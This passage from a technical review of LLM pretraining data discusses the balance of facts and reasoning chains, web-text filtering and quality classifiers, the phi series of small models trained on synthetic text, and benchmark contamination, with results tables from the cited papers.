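where L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the share of facts that never appear in one. If a fifth of the facts are missing from the chains, the best weight is 0.56 for two-step chains and 0.61 for four-step chains. It always lies between one third and two thirds, so neither kind of text can do the job alone. One might expect harder reasoning to call for more worked reasoning, but longer chains push the weight the other way. The researchers' explanation is that each long chain uses up more of the budget, which makes broad coverage of the facts more valuable. In a similar task written in English, where a model had to follow relationships between 32 people, a mixture beat both extremes in every setting they report.

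They then pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of maths text, mixing general web pages about maths with worked solutions. They measured the loss on GSM8K solutions:

| Share of worked solutions | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.785 |
| 10% | 1.613 |
| 20% | 1.608 |
| 30% | 1.674 |
| 50% | 1.768 |
| 100% | 7.513 |

Training worked best when worked solutions made up a fifth of the training data, and the benefit had almost disappeared when they made up half. Holding the solutions back until later in training didn't help, so there was no sign that a model should learn facts before reasoning.

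The 100% figure overstates the case because the collection of worked solutions held only 277 million tokens, so the model went through it about 36 times and overfitted. Wang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter network on pairs of instructions and responses, with no raw web text. They had 40 billion different tokens and went through them about one and a half times, and the model scored 84.5% on GSM8K. Variety seems to matter more than the presence of ordinary web pages. The model also scored 60.7% on MMLU, so its training data must have contained plenty of facts.

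Which facts are left out also matters. Huang and colleagues used web pages about maths, and their single facts are the ones that the chains use. Their result is a good argument against a model that knows nothing, but it doesn't support keeping the football results.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments trains models of several sizes on data with only incidental facts removed and then measures their reasoning. Cohen and colleagues come closest, but their software removed famous names along with obscure ones, so their models missed basic facts such as the capital of France as well as incidental ones such as sports scores. They also trained on very little text, from about 18 tokens per parameter for their smallest model to less than one for their largest, compared with roughly 870 for phi-3-mini. If facts displace reasoning only when a network's capacity is full, the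 effect might not have appeared in their models.

A fair test could reuse their method, replacing only the rare names with placeholders so that both versions of the text had the same sentences and nearly the same length. It would train models from about 100 million to several billion parameters on hundreds of tokens per parameter, and score them on maths and code as well as reading.

Leaving out obscure facts may have little effect, because small models hold few of them to begin with, as Li's questions suggest. The facts they do hold are mostly common ones. Removing those would free more space, but it would also remove many of the things a model has to reason about.

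## How web text is filtered and what filtering changes in a model

Cohen and colleagues removed names from the text but kept every sentence. Model builders usually filter more crudely, by discarding whole pages.

### From a crawl to training text

Common Crawl saves web pages as HTML, so model builders first have to extract the text. The archive's own plain-text version keeps menus, login prompts and legal notices. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a test bed for comparing training sets, gives the example of a 1990 newspaper guide to flea markets that comes with about a hundred lines of menus and links. Better extraction software cut the average page from 2,824 tokens to 1,329. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.1 after training on the better-extracted text and 20.7 after training on the plain-text version. The score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 means random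 guessing and 100 is perfect.

The next filters remove far more. Mohri and colleagues applied several of them to their smallest random sample of Common Crawl:

| Filter | What it removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a language classifier doesn't rate as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two uses of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
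| RefinedWeb rules | Pages that fail any of the above or several similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Duplicates and low-scoring pages in what the RefinedWeb rules leave | 2.1% |

They applied each of the first three filters separately to the whole sample. The filters remove many of the same pages. If they removed pages independently of one another, the three together would leave 6.4% of the sample, but the RefinedWeb rules, which include all three and more, leave 13%. Nearly three-quarters of the sample fails the English filter, so most of what the builder of an English model discards is removed because of its language, not its quality.

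Li and colleagues' DCLM-Baseline dataset keeps about a sixth of the tokens that pass the RefinedWeb rules. It contains 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the full pool of 240 trillion. The share kept from the sample, 2.1%, is probably higher because a small random sample rarely contains two copies of the same page.

The rules mostly test a page's form. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face chose some of them. The team computed over 50 statistics for two sets of pages, one of which was visibly worse, and looked for values that were more common in the worse set. This produced 16 candidate rules. The team trained a model on the pages each rule kept, then chose the three rules that helped most. One of these removes any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation. A table of football results would probably fail this rule, while a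 match report with the same scores in full sentences would pass. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

Removing duplicates can also change quality, and not always for the better. FineWeb's method, MinHash, reduces each page to 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. Two pages have the same value for any one number with probability s, the share of their five-word sequences that they have in common. The method treats them as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

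1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The method has a 77% chance of matching two pages that are 75% alike and a 98.8% chance of matching two that are 85% alike. When the team ran it across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest, it removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In one old snapshot, a model trained on the remaining 10% was worse than one trained on the removed text, and the remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages presumably stay online for years and appear again in later snapshots. The team therefore went back to removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

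### How a quality classifier works

To find well-formed pages that are also worth learning from, builders train a classifier to tell a small set of good examples from a random set of ordinary web pages. Li and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of each kind. fastText uses the words and short word sequences in a document, but not how its sentences fit together. The trained classifier then scores every page in the pool by how closely it resembles the good examples.

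To keep the top 10% of the text, the builder scores a sample of the pool, finds the threshold score that only 10% of the sampled text exceeds, and discards every page in the pool that scores below it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a paper from Apple, found that a sample of 100,000 pages was enough to set a stable threshold.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, work out what an ideal classifier of this kind measures. If p_good(x) is how common a document like x is among the good examples and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web, the score is

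s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Suppose that science explanations make up 2% of the good examples and 0.5% of the web, and that news articles make up 6% of both. The explanations score 0.8 and the news articles 0.5, even though the good examples contain three times as much news as science explanations. A high score therefore means that a document is more typical of the good examples than of the web, though documents like it may still be rare among the good examples.

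Penedo and colleagues got their examples from a language model instead. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level, trained a small model to predict the ratings, and ran it over FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a later dataset, a minimum score of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens (36%) and a minimum of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion (9%). Penedo and colleagues chose 3 and called the result FineWeb-Edu. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. A model of the same size trained on the same number of FineWeb tokens scored 33% and 46%.

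Developers still train models on this text. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists it among its training data, along with FineMath, a collection of text rated for clear logical reasoning and step-by-step solutions.

The choice of good examples matters a lot. Li and colleagues compared four sets by training 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% that each one selected:

| Good examples | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
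|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, plus simple explanations from Reddit | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages that Reddit users linked to | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The winning set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses, with popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the set is mostly questions and answers, with little text resembling an encyclopedia or a book. The benchmarks are also largely questions and answers, which may be part of why this set won.

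Other plausible definitions of quality did worse. In Li and colleagues' tests with 1.4-billion-parameter models, keeping only pages from the most linked-to websites gave a score of 26.1, lower than the 27.5 with no quality filter. Asking a language model whether each page was well written and had useful facts gave 28.6, and fastText with the winning examples gave 30.2.

### Choosing the target on purpose

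Li and colleagues arrived at their good examples by trying candidates and checking the benchmark scores, so the benchmarks shaped the filter indirectly. The Apple team used them directly, in a method called BETR, for benchmark-targeted ranking. It has three steps:

1. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, processes 10 million web pages and over 14,000 benchmark questions with their answers.
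2. For each question, the method ranks the 10 million pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank it gets for any question.
3. A fastText classifier learns to tell the top 10% of these pages from the rest. The team runs it over the whole pool and keeps the top 10% of tokens.

To reach the top tenth, a page had to be among the 200 or so closest pages to at least one question. Even these pages scored only about 0.5 for similarity to the question, on a scale where 1 means identical. The method therefore mostly finds pages on related subjects rather than copies of the questions. The team selected pages using only the benchmarks' practice questions, and using the test questions instead made no real difference.

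Scoring pages by their best match gave an average benchmark score of 62.2, compared with 58.2 for scoring by average similarity to all the questions. Training a classifier to separate benchmark questions from web pages, instead of ranking the pages, also did worse than best-match scoring. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, probably because questions look so different from web pages that it could tell them apart without learning anything about their subjects.

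The team also selected text for one benchmark at a time. These are some scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, such as which of two ways of doing a household task would work.

| Text selected for | PIQA | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no quality filter) | 78.2 | 33.7 | 68.4 | 27.4 |
| PIQA | 82.6 | 17.3 | 66.8 | 27.0 |
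| TriviaQA | 75.1 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 42.2 |
| WinoGrande | 81.1 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 27.7 |
| MMLU | 74.1 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 53.0 |
| All ten benchmarks | 81.3 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 48.9 |

Each selection did best on the benchmark it targeted, but usually lowered scores on others. Selecting for PIQA halved the model's score on trivia, so a filter can make a model learn fewer incidental facts. Losing that trivia didn't help the model on WinoGrande or MMLU, where it did no better than with no filter. This is only weak evidence against displacement, though, because a network that has seen 20 tokens per parameter is unlikely to have run out of capacity.

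Selecting text for all ten benchmarks together avoids most of these losses on the ten, but models can still do worse on other benchmarks. The team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens and tested them on 39 other benchmarks. With one pool, the model trained on text selected for the original ten averaged 44.2, the same as the unfiltered model. On the maths and logic tests among the 39, it scored 20.8, while the unfiltered model scored 22.5. With the other pool, it beat the unfiltered model on both measures, by 48.5 to 45.0 and by 25.5 to 22.7. Selecting for the 39 gave higher averages with both pools.

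Two selections can also consist mostly of different pages and still train similarly good models. The DCLM-Baseline filter and BETR, when aimed at the 39 benchmarks, shared 32% of their top pages, and the models trained on their selections scored almost the same on both sets of benchmarks.

### Which abilities gain most

The team expressed BETR's gains as compute multipliers averaged over a wide range of training budgets, which don't show how the gains change with size. The baseline text had already been extracted and cleaned with rules but not filtered for quality, so the multipliers measure only the last stage of the pipeline. A multiplier below 1 means that a model trained on filtered text needs more compute to reach the same score than one trained on unfiltered text.

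| Benchmark | What it tests | Text selected for these ten | Text selected for the 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| SciQ | Science questions | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| Lambada | Guessing the last word of a story | 4.5 | 3.3 |
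| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most sensible ending | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The team's explanation is that filtering works best when the information needed for a test is concentrated in particular documents. A page about photosynthesis helps with several school science questions, and a filter can make such pages many times more common in the training text. Almost any page of ordinary prose gives practice in working out what "it" refers to, so there's little for a filter to concentrate. The smaller gains on quiz questions also fit this explanation, because the answers are scattered over a huge number of pages on unrelated subjects.

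PIQA fits this pattern less well, because it tests common sense and still has a multiplier of 9.5. Part of the reason is that when extra compute hardly raises a score, even a modest gain from filtering counts as a large multiplier. On the team's other pool, selection added 3.1 points on PIQA and 2.6 on WinoGrande for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, but the multipliers were 9.7 and 1.9. Training on ten times as many unfiltered tokens would have added 2.5 points on PIQA and 4.8 on WinoGrande.

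Filtering seems to help a small model mainly by giving it more of a certain kind of knowledge per token. In these results, school science gained the most and WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, gained the least. We would expect the reverse if filtering worked by protecting the model's core capabilities from trivia. Basic language skills need little protection anyway, since by the earlier estimate even a full network would keep them.

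There is less evidence on reasoning. None of the ten benchmarks tests long chains of reasoning or following instructions, so a gain in either could have gone unnoticed. The drop on maths and logic with one pool suggests that a filter aimed at general knowledge can remove text that helps a model learn to reason.

### Removing bad text or finding good text

Many builders think of a quality filter as a way to get more text like their good examples. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this with 350-million-parameter models. They trained classifiers on several sets of good examples, filtered a large web pool at different keep rates, and measured each model's accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the good examples.

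As the filters became stricter, accuracy generally rose, while the loss on the good examples usually fell at first and then rose again. The one exception was the classifier trained on ARC-Easy, where the loss kept falling. For two of the sets, the strictest filters gave a higher loss on the good examples than training on the unfiltered pool did. So a filter can improve a model's benchmark scores while making it worse at predicting the text that the filter's builder chose as an example of quality.

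This happens because the scoring formula favors kinds of documents that are rarer on the web than among the good examples, and a strict filter keeps only those. In the invented case above, a cutoff of 0.6 would remove all the news, though news makes up more of the good examples than science explanations do. The researchers checked this by dividing one set of good examples into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top tenth fell steadily, while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The top tenth was also closest in content to ARC-Easy, which explains why accuracy improved.

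A cutoff also leaves the mix of the surviving pages unchanged. If the cutoff in the invented case were 0.4, both kinds of text would survive, and news would be 12 times as common as science explanations, as it is on the web. Among the good examples, news is only three times as common. Nait Saada and colleagues compared ordinary filtering with a method that resamples the web to match the good examples. Models trained on the resampled text had a lower loss on the good examples, but when those examples were a general set, models trained on the filtered text scored better on benchmarks.

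They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad data at scale, not by finding a tiny "golden" subset. Their most striking experiment supports this less well than it seems to. They used one classifier to select the top 20% of the web pool, then trained a second classifier with that selection as its good examples. A model trained on the top 1% chosen by the second classifier reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained directly on the 20% selection. But that selection was itself loosely filtered web text, so the experiment mostly compares a strict filter with a loose one. Keeping only 1% also seems closer to finding a golden subset than to removing bad data.

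Li and colleagues provide better evidence that filtered web text can beat hand-picked sources. They replaced a third of a 1.4-billion-parameter model's training text with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This raised the average score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the rest of the text came from C4, an older and less carefully filtered web dataset, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest came from DCLM-Baseline.

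Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a stricter test of quality. Text counts as cleaner if a model trained on it has a lower loss on the dirtier text than a model trained on the dirtier text itself. When they made text dirtier by shuffling the words of some documents, the cleaner versions mostly passed. Text with higher classifier scores didn't pass consistently, and they suggest that the scores are closer to a measure of style or subject than of quality.

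### Facts within a page

Filtering by subject removes some trivia. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu contains a smaller share of pages about entertainment and travel than FineWeb does. They also compared how well models trained on each dataset predicted Wikipedia articles, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The FineWeb-Edu model did worse than the FineWeb model on sports (14.7 against 11.3) and on arts and entertainment (19.0 against 13.7), but better on fields of mathematics (9.9 against 12.7) and biology (10.2 against 12.7).

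The second model learned less about football and more about science, which looks like the trade-off Microsoft described for phi-3. But both models trained on the same number of tokens, and the educational text contains more science, so the second model would have learned more science even if it had capacity to spare.

Because the filter scores whole pages, it also lets many incidental facts through. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and these pages contain many names and dates that are rarely useful to a small model.

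Some methods filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Li and colleagues mention Rho-1, which keeps documents whole but ignores the loss on tokens it predicts to be low quality. A developer could in principle use a similar method to ignore the score of a match but still train on the sentence that explains why the home side lost. That would require an estimate of how useful each fact is, which a classifier trained to recognise good pages doesn't provide.

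## Small models trained on curated and synthetic text

Filtering can only select from pages that people have already written. Developers who want fewer stray facts and more worked explanations can also generate text with a larger language model. Between 2023 and 2024, Microsoft trained a series of small models on a combination of heavily filtered text and synthetic text, and the models' scores popularized the case for data quality.

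### From children's stories to phi-3

Eldan and Li (2023) observed in *TinyStories* that networks of about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few coherent words, even after long training. They wondered whether ordinary text left such networks "overwhelmed by the amount and variety of information" and kept them from learning how language works. This is an early form of the displacement argument.

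To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a three- or four-year-old would know. Without further constraints, the models kept producing very similar stories. So for each story, the researchers drew a verb, a noun and an adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 words and required the model to use all three.

Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters learned from these stories to write several consistent paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. In one prompt, a girl tastes some soup and makes a face. In the continuation by GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the soup is too old, and the girl then insists that she likes it old. In the continuation by a 28-million-parameter network trained on the stories, she finds the soup bitter, and her friend offers her bread and cheese. Size still affected the output of networks trained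 on the stories. When Lily's mother refuses her a dog in another prompt, Lily asks for a dog again in the continuation by a 2.5-million-parameter network, while she asks her father for a cat in the one by a 33-million-parameter network.

The comparison with GPT-2 XL favours the tiny networks, because Eldan and Li both trained and tested them on children's stories. GPT-2 XL was trained on web pages and had far more to learn. GPT-4 graded the models' continuations of about 50 story openings. The stories' simple words also make the language itself easier to learn, so the experiment doesn't show that removing facts made the difference.

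*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, June 2023) applied a similar idea to computer code. Its model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 6 billion tokens of "textbook quality" web data and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises that GPT-3.5 wrote. According to *Dr. Boot* (2025), the team filtered the web data with a classifier, trained using GPT-4, that recognises code of high educational value. After four days of training on eight GPUs, phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. PaLM-Coder, with 540 billion parameters, had solved 35.9%.

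Phi-1.5 followed in September with the same architecture. Microsoft added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic, textbook-like text on common sense and general knowledge, generated from 20,000 chosen topics. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the filtered code was the only part of Phi-1.5's training data not written by a model. Phi-2 came later that year with 2.7 billion parameters, and Microsoft said it matched models 25 times larger that were trained on regular data.

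By the time Phi-3-mini was released in April 2024, the Phi models were again training on ordinary web pages. Phi-3-mini trained on 3.3 trillion tokens in two phases. The first used mostly web pages to teach general knowledge and language. The second mixed a more strictly filtered subset of those pages with synthetic text to teach logical reasoning and niche skills. The model scored 69% on MMLU, close to GPT-3.5's 71%. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper on fully synthetic training, notes that relying on a single way of generating text, as phi-1.5 did, risks a collapse in variety.

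### Strong reasoning and weak recall

These are scores from the *Phi-3 Technical Report*, which tested every model in the same way:

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 56.3 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 45.2 |
| phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 68.8 | 82.5 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| phi-3-small | 7 billion | 75.7 | 89.6 | 61.0 | 58.1 |
| phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 78.0 | 91.0 | 62.2 | 73.9 |
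| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 61.7 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 66.5 | 77.4 | 60.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | unpublished | 71.4 | 78.1 | 62.2 | 85.8 |

Phi-3-mini scores 36 points higher than Mistral 7B on school maths but 11 points lower on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. Microsoft attributes the weak recall to limited capacity, but that is unlikely to be the only cause. The 7-billion-parameter version has nearly twice as many parameters as phi-3-mini, yet it scores 6 points lower on TriviaQA, and 17 points lower than Mistral 7B, which is the same size. Capacity can't explain either of these differences, so the training text probably accounts for much of them.

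Microsoft remarked that some benchmarks improved much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion. In the table, this is true of MMLU, which gained 6.9 points and then 2.3, and of WinoGrande, which gained 10.7 points and then nothing. But scores on TriviaQA and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, fell at 7 billion parameters and then rose by 15.8 and 18.5 points at 14 billion. The average gain across all 20 benchmarks was 3.9 points in the first step and still 3.1 in the second.

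Phi-3-mini and phi-3-medium are easier to compare because they share an architecture, a vocabulary and a dataset, although phi-3-medium trained on more tokens (4.8 trillion). Phi-3-medium's average score was 7 points higher. It is still unclear whether the training recipe helps a 14-billion-parameter model less than a smaller one, since Microsoft trained no models of these two sizes on ordinary web text.

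### Phi-4 and training without web pages

In December 2024 Microsoft released phi-4, another model with 14 billion parameters, which was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens and rewritten web pages another 15%. Filtered web pages supplied 15%, code 20%, and books, academic papers and similar sources 10%. The synthetic and rewritten text made up only 18% of the distinct tokens, because the model trained on the synthetic text nearly 14 times and on the filtered web pages barely more than once.

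To make the synthetic text, the team picked passages with a lot of reasoning from web pages, books and code, and had language models turn them into exercises, discussions and worked solutions. The team also prompted a model to criticise and revise its own drafts. For questions collected from websites, the team sampled several answers to each and discarded the question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if none did, because it was too hard or ambiguous.

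The report's explanation of why this works differs from the one Microsoft gave for phi-3. A person writing up a maths solution may put the answer first, after finding it by trial and error, and a network can't predict that answer from the preceding text. When a model writes the solution, it predicts each token from the previous ones, so the steps are easier for a network to learn. Abdin and colleagues call this a form of "spoonfeeding". The explanation doesn't involve capacity, so it should apply to large networks as well as small ones.

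Phi-4 scored 84.8% on MMLU and 80.4% on MATH, against 88.1% and 74.6% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger model. On SimpleQA it scored 3.0, while GPT-4o scored 39.4 and phi-3-medium 7.6. The drop from phi-3 overstates phi-4's lack of factual knowledge, because Microsoft trained it to decline questions it probably couldn't answer. Before that training, phi-4 scored higher than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which scored 5.4. Even so, the phi-4 technical report says the model is "fundamentally limited by its size" on factual knowledge and sometimes invents a biography when a user asks about a plausible-sounding name.

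Phi-4 was pretrained on twice as many tokens as phi-3-medium. After pretraining, it scored 8.9 points higher on MATH but 0.7 points lower on TriviaQA. This matches Li's finding that newer models reason better than older models of the same size but don't contain more knowledge.

The team also trained models of 13 billion parameters on no ordinary web pages at all. These are their scores relative to phi-3-medium, in points:

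| Training text | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | +0.8 | +2.2 | +12.1 | +4.9 | −14.8 |
| Half synthetic, half rewritten web pages | +0.3 | +1.8 | +13.3 | +8.1 | −7.7 |

The synthetic-only model knows much less trivia and does better at maths and code. Its training text was full of maths and code practice, which is enough to explain the gain without displacement, where facts compete with reasoning for space in the model. The model that also saw rewritten web pages counts against displacement, because it scored about 7 points higher on trivia than the synthetic-only model and 3 points higher on MATH, when displacement should have lowered its MATH score.

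Shorter runs of a trillion tokens showed that a model can gain factual knowledge with little loss in math. A model trained on a mixture of synthetic text and filtered web pages scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA than one trained on the mixture Microsoft finally chose. It scored only 0.7 points lower on each of GSM8K and MATH, but 4.3 points lower on HumanEval.

The same runs give some evidence on whether the best training data depends on model size. Abdin and colleagues tested data mixtures on 7-billion-parameter models and applied the results to phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, because mixtures that differed enough ranked much the same at both sizes. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's earlier suspicion that the phi-3 mixture suited its smaller models better. But doubling the size is a small change, and the ranking could still differ between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters.

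### Contaminated benchmarks

Small models trained on curated or synthetic text may score well on benchmarks because that text contained the benchmark questions. This risk is serious for synthetic text, because a model that writes exercises may reproduce ones it has seen. Developers usually check for copied questions by searching for long runs of matching words, but Abdin and colleagues concede that this misses rephrased questions.

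At the company Scale AI, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new school maths problems, called GSM1k, in the style of GSM8K. They matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. People with 15 minutes to spare solved 4.1 of the old problems on average and 4.4 of the new ones, so the new problems aren't harder. These are some of the models' scores, in percent:

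| Model | Parameters | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 32.4 | 27.4 |
| phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 56.6 | 50.4 |
| phi-3-mini, short inputs | 3.8 billion | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| phi-3-mini, long inputs | 3.8 billion | 75.7 | 74.6 |
| phi-3-medium, short inputs | 14 billion | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3, tuned on instructions | 8 billion | 75.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 55.2 | 54.4 |
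| GPT-4 | unpublished | 91.1 | 92.3 |

Every phi model scored lower on the new problems, and Zhang and colleagues count the family among those that are systematically overfitted. But Llama 3's score fell by as much as phi-2's. Each measured drop is also imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 2 points, and the scores of the two versions of phi-3-mini fell by 4.0 and 1.1 points.

The drops are too small to explain the phi models' lead. Phi-2 solved half of the problems it could not have seen in training, almost as many as a Llama 2 model with about 25 times as many parameters. Leaks may not explain all of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K questions, a sign that they had seen them in training, tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collect training data that resembles the benchmarks,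 or release whichever version of a model does best on them.

Microsoft tested phi-4 on the American AMC-10 and AMC-12 maths contests of November 2024, which took place after Microsoft had collected all the model's training data. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, including frontier ones. This is good evidence that leaked test questions don't account for its maths scores.

However, new questions don't show whether a model has practised only a narrow kind of task. GSM1k resembles GSM8K by design, so a model trained on many synthetic school maths problems should do well on both. Phi-1's last training stage used coding exercises, which also make up HumanEval. Results look worse on tests the recipe didn't target. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, phi-4 scored 63.0 and Qwen 2.5 of the same size scored 78.7. Abdin and colleagues attribute this partly to synthetic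 data that concentrated on questions and reasoning. Following instructions is also a core capability, so a recipe that keeps trivia from crowding out core capabilities should have produced a better score.

### Knowledge from the model that wrote the text

Training a small model on a larger one's output is a form of distillation, and Abdin and colleagues say that the earlier phi models largely distilled GPT-4. GPT-4 was trained on far more text, and the exercises and explanations it writes pass on some of what it learned. So "data quality" in these experiments partly means access to a much larger model. The small models are no less useful for this, but the compute used to train phi-1 doesn't include much of the compute needed to produce its data.

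The Phi-4 Technical Report cites, as evidence that phi-4 goes beyond distillation, its higher scores than GPT-4o, which the report calls phi-4's teacher, on MATH and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA (56.1 against 50.6 on GPQA). This is suggestive but not conclusive, because for many training questions the team sampled several answers and kept the most common one, which is usually more reliable than a single answer. A student trained on such answers can outscore its teacher's single attempts even if it has no knowledge that the teacher lacks.

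Rewriting carries the same risk for facts. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes web pages that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rewrote using another team's prompt. Training on them improved knowledge scores, but the researchers warn that the rewritten pages may reflect information from the rewriting model's training as well as from the original pages.

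### Controlled comparisons of synthetic text

The phi reports mostly compare finished models that differ in many ways. More recent work with open data allows fairer tests. In 2024, Hugging Face openly reproduced the phi-1.5 recipe with Cosmopedia-1b. In September 2026, researchers at the company Pleias and several universities published the SYNTH dataset, described in *It's All Training*. They started from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, and generated almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. They generated about a hundred queries from each passage, varying the type, difficulty, style and language. A fifth of the queries called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, so that the model wouldn't learn to answer every question confidently.

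The main SYNTH model has 594 million parameters and was trained on 158 billion tokens. For comparison, the team trained two networks with the same design and compute, one on English Wikipedia and one on text from PDF files. These networks couldn't produce valid multiple-choice answers until the team tuned them on conversations and exam questions. Even then, the SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

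This comparison is better than any in the phi reports, but its baselines were weak. Both scored at chance on MMLU, and neither was trained on a filtered general web collection such as FineWeb-Edu. SYNTH also contains multiple-choice questions throughout, while the baselines were trained on that format only in a tuning stage that added 0.2% to their compute.

Removing the reasoning from SYNTH's answers while keeping the number of tokens fixed barely changed multiple-choice accuracy, which fell from 42.2% to 41.8%. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%, mostly on truthfulness and nuclear science questions. Factual recall hardly changed, so using part of the training text for reasoning traces didn't make the model worse at recalling facts.

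SYNTH's narrow source also lets researchers test whether the generator passed on its own knowledge. When asked about roughly 500 subjects from the source articles, the largest model, a 13-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts network, declined to answer for 20% of them. For 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the source, it declined for 67%, and the share of its checkable claims that were correct fell from 82% to 62%. If the generator had passed on much of its general knowledge, the model should have done better on the new subjects. The narrow source also leaves the models well behind the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 on benchmarks that reward broad knowledge from the web.

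Rewriting web pages keeps more of that breadth. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* tests 400-million-parameter models trained on plain rephrasings of web pages and on versions that put the pages' content into structured formats. Leaving out the structured versions lowered world-knowledge scores by 4.6% and commonsense scores by 2.6%, while leaving out the rephrasings lowered HellaSwag scores by 4.0%. Rewriting therefore seems to help partly by presenting the same facts in several forms, which agrees with the biography experiments. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varies the prompt, the rewriting model and the source pages separately, training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination. It uses the best combination to generate a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

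Clean, orderly synthetic data doesn't always help. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested starting a network on nested brackets, patterns from cellular automata, reference material or code before training it on ordinary text. When the total compute was the same, the extra stage never beat training on ordinary text from the start, including in a run with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. The networks also forgot the early material later in training. Most of this data is very different from the textbooks and rewritten pages of the phi recipe, so the result doesn't contradict that recipe.

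### Why success at one size isn't enough

Phi-1 shows that a small model trained on carefully chosen data can beat a large one trained on ordinary data. This doesn't establish that switching from ordinary to chosen data helps small models more than large ones. Testing that requires four models, a small and a large one trained on each kind of data.

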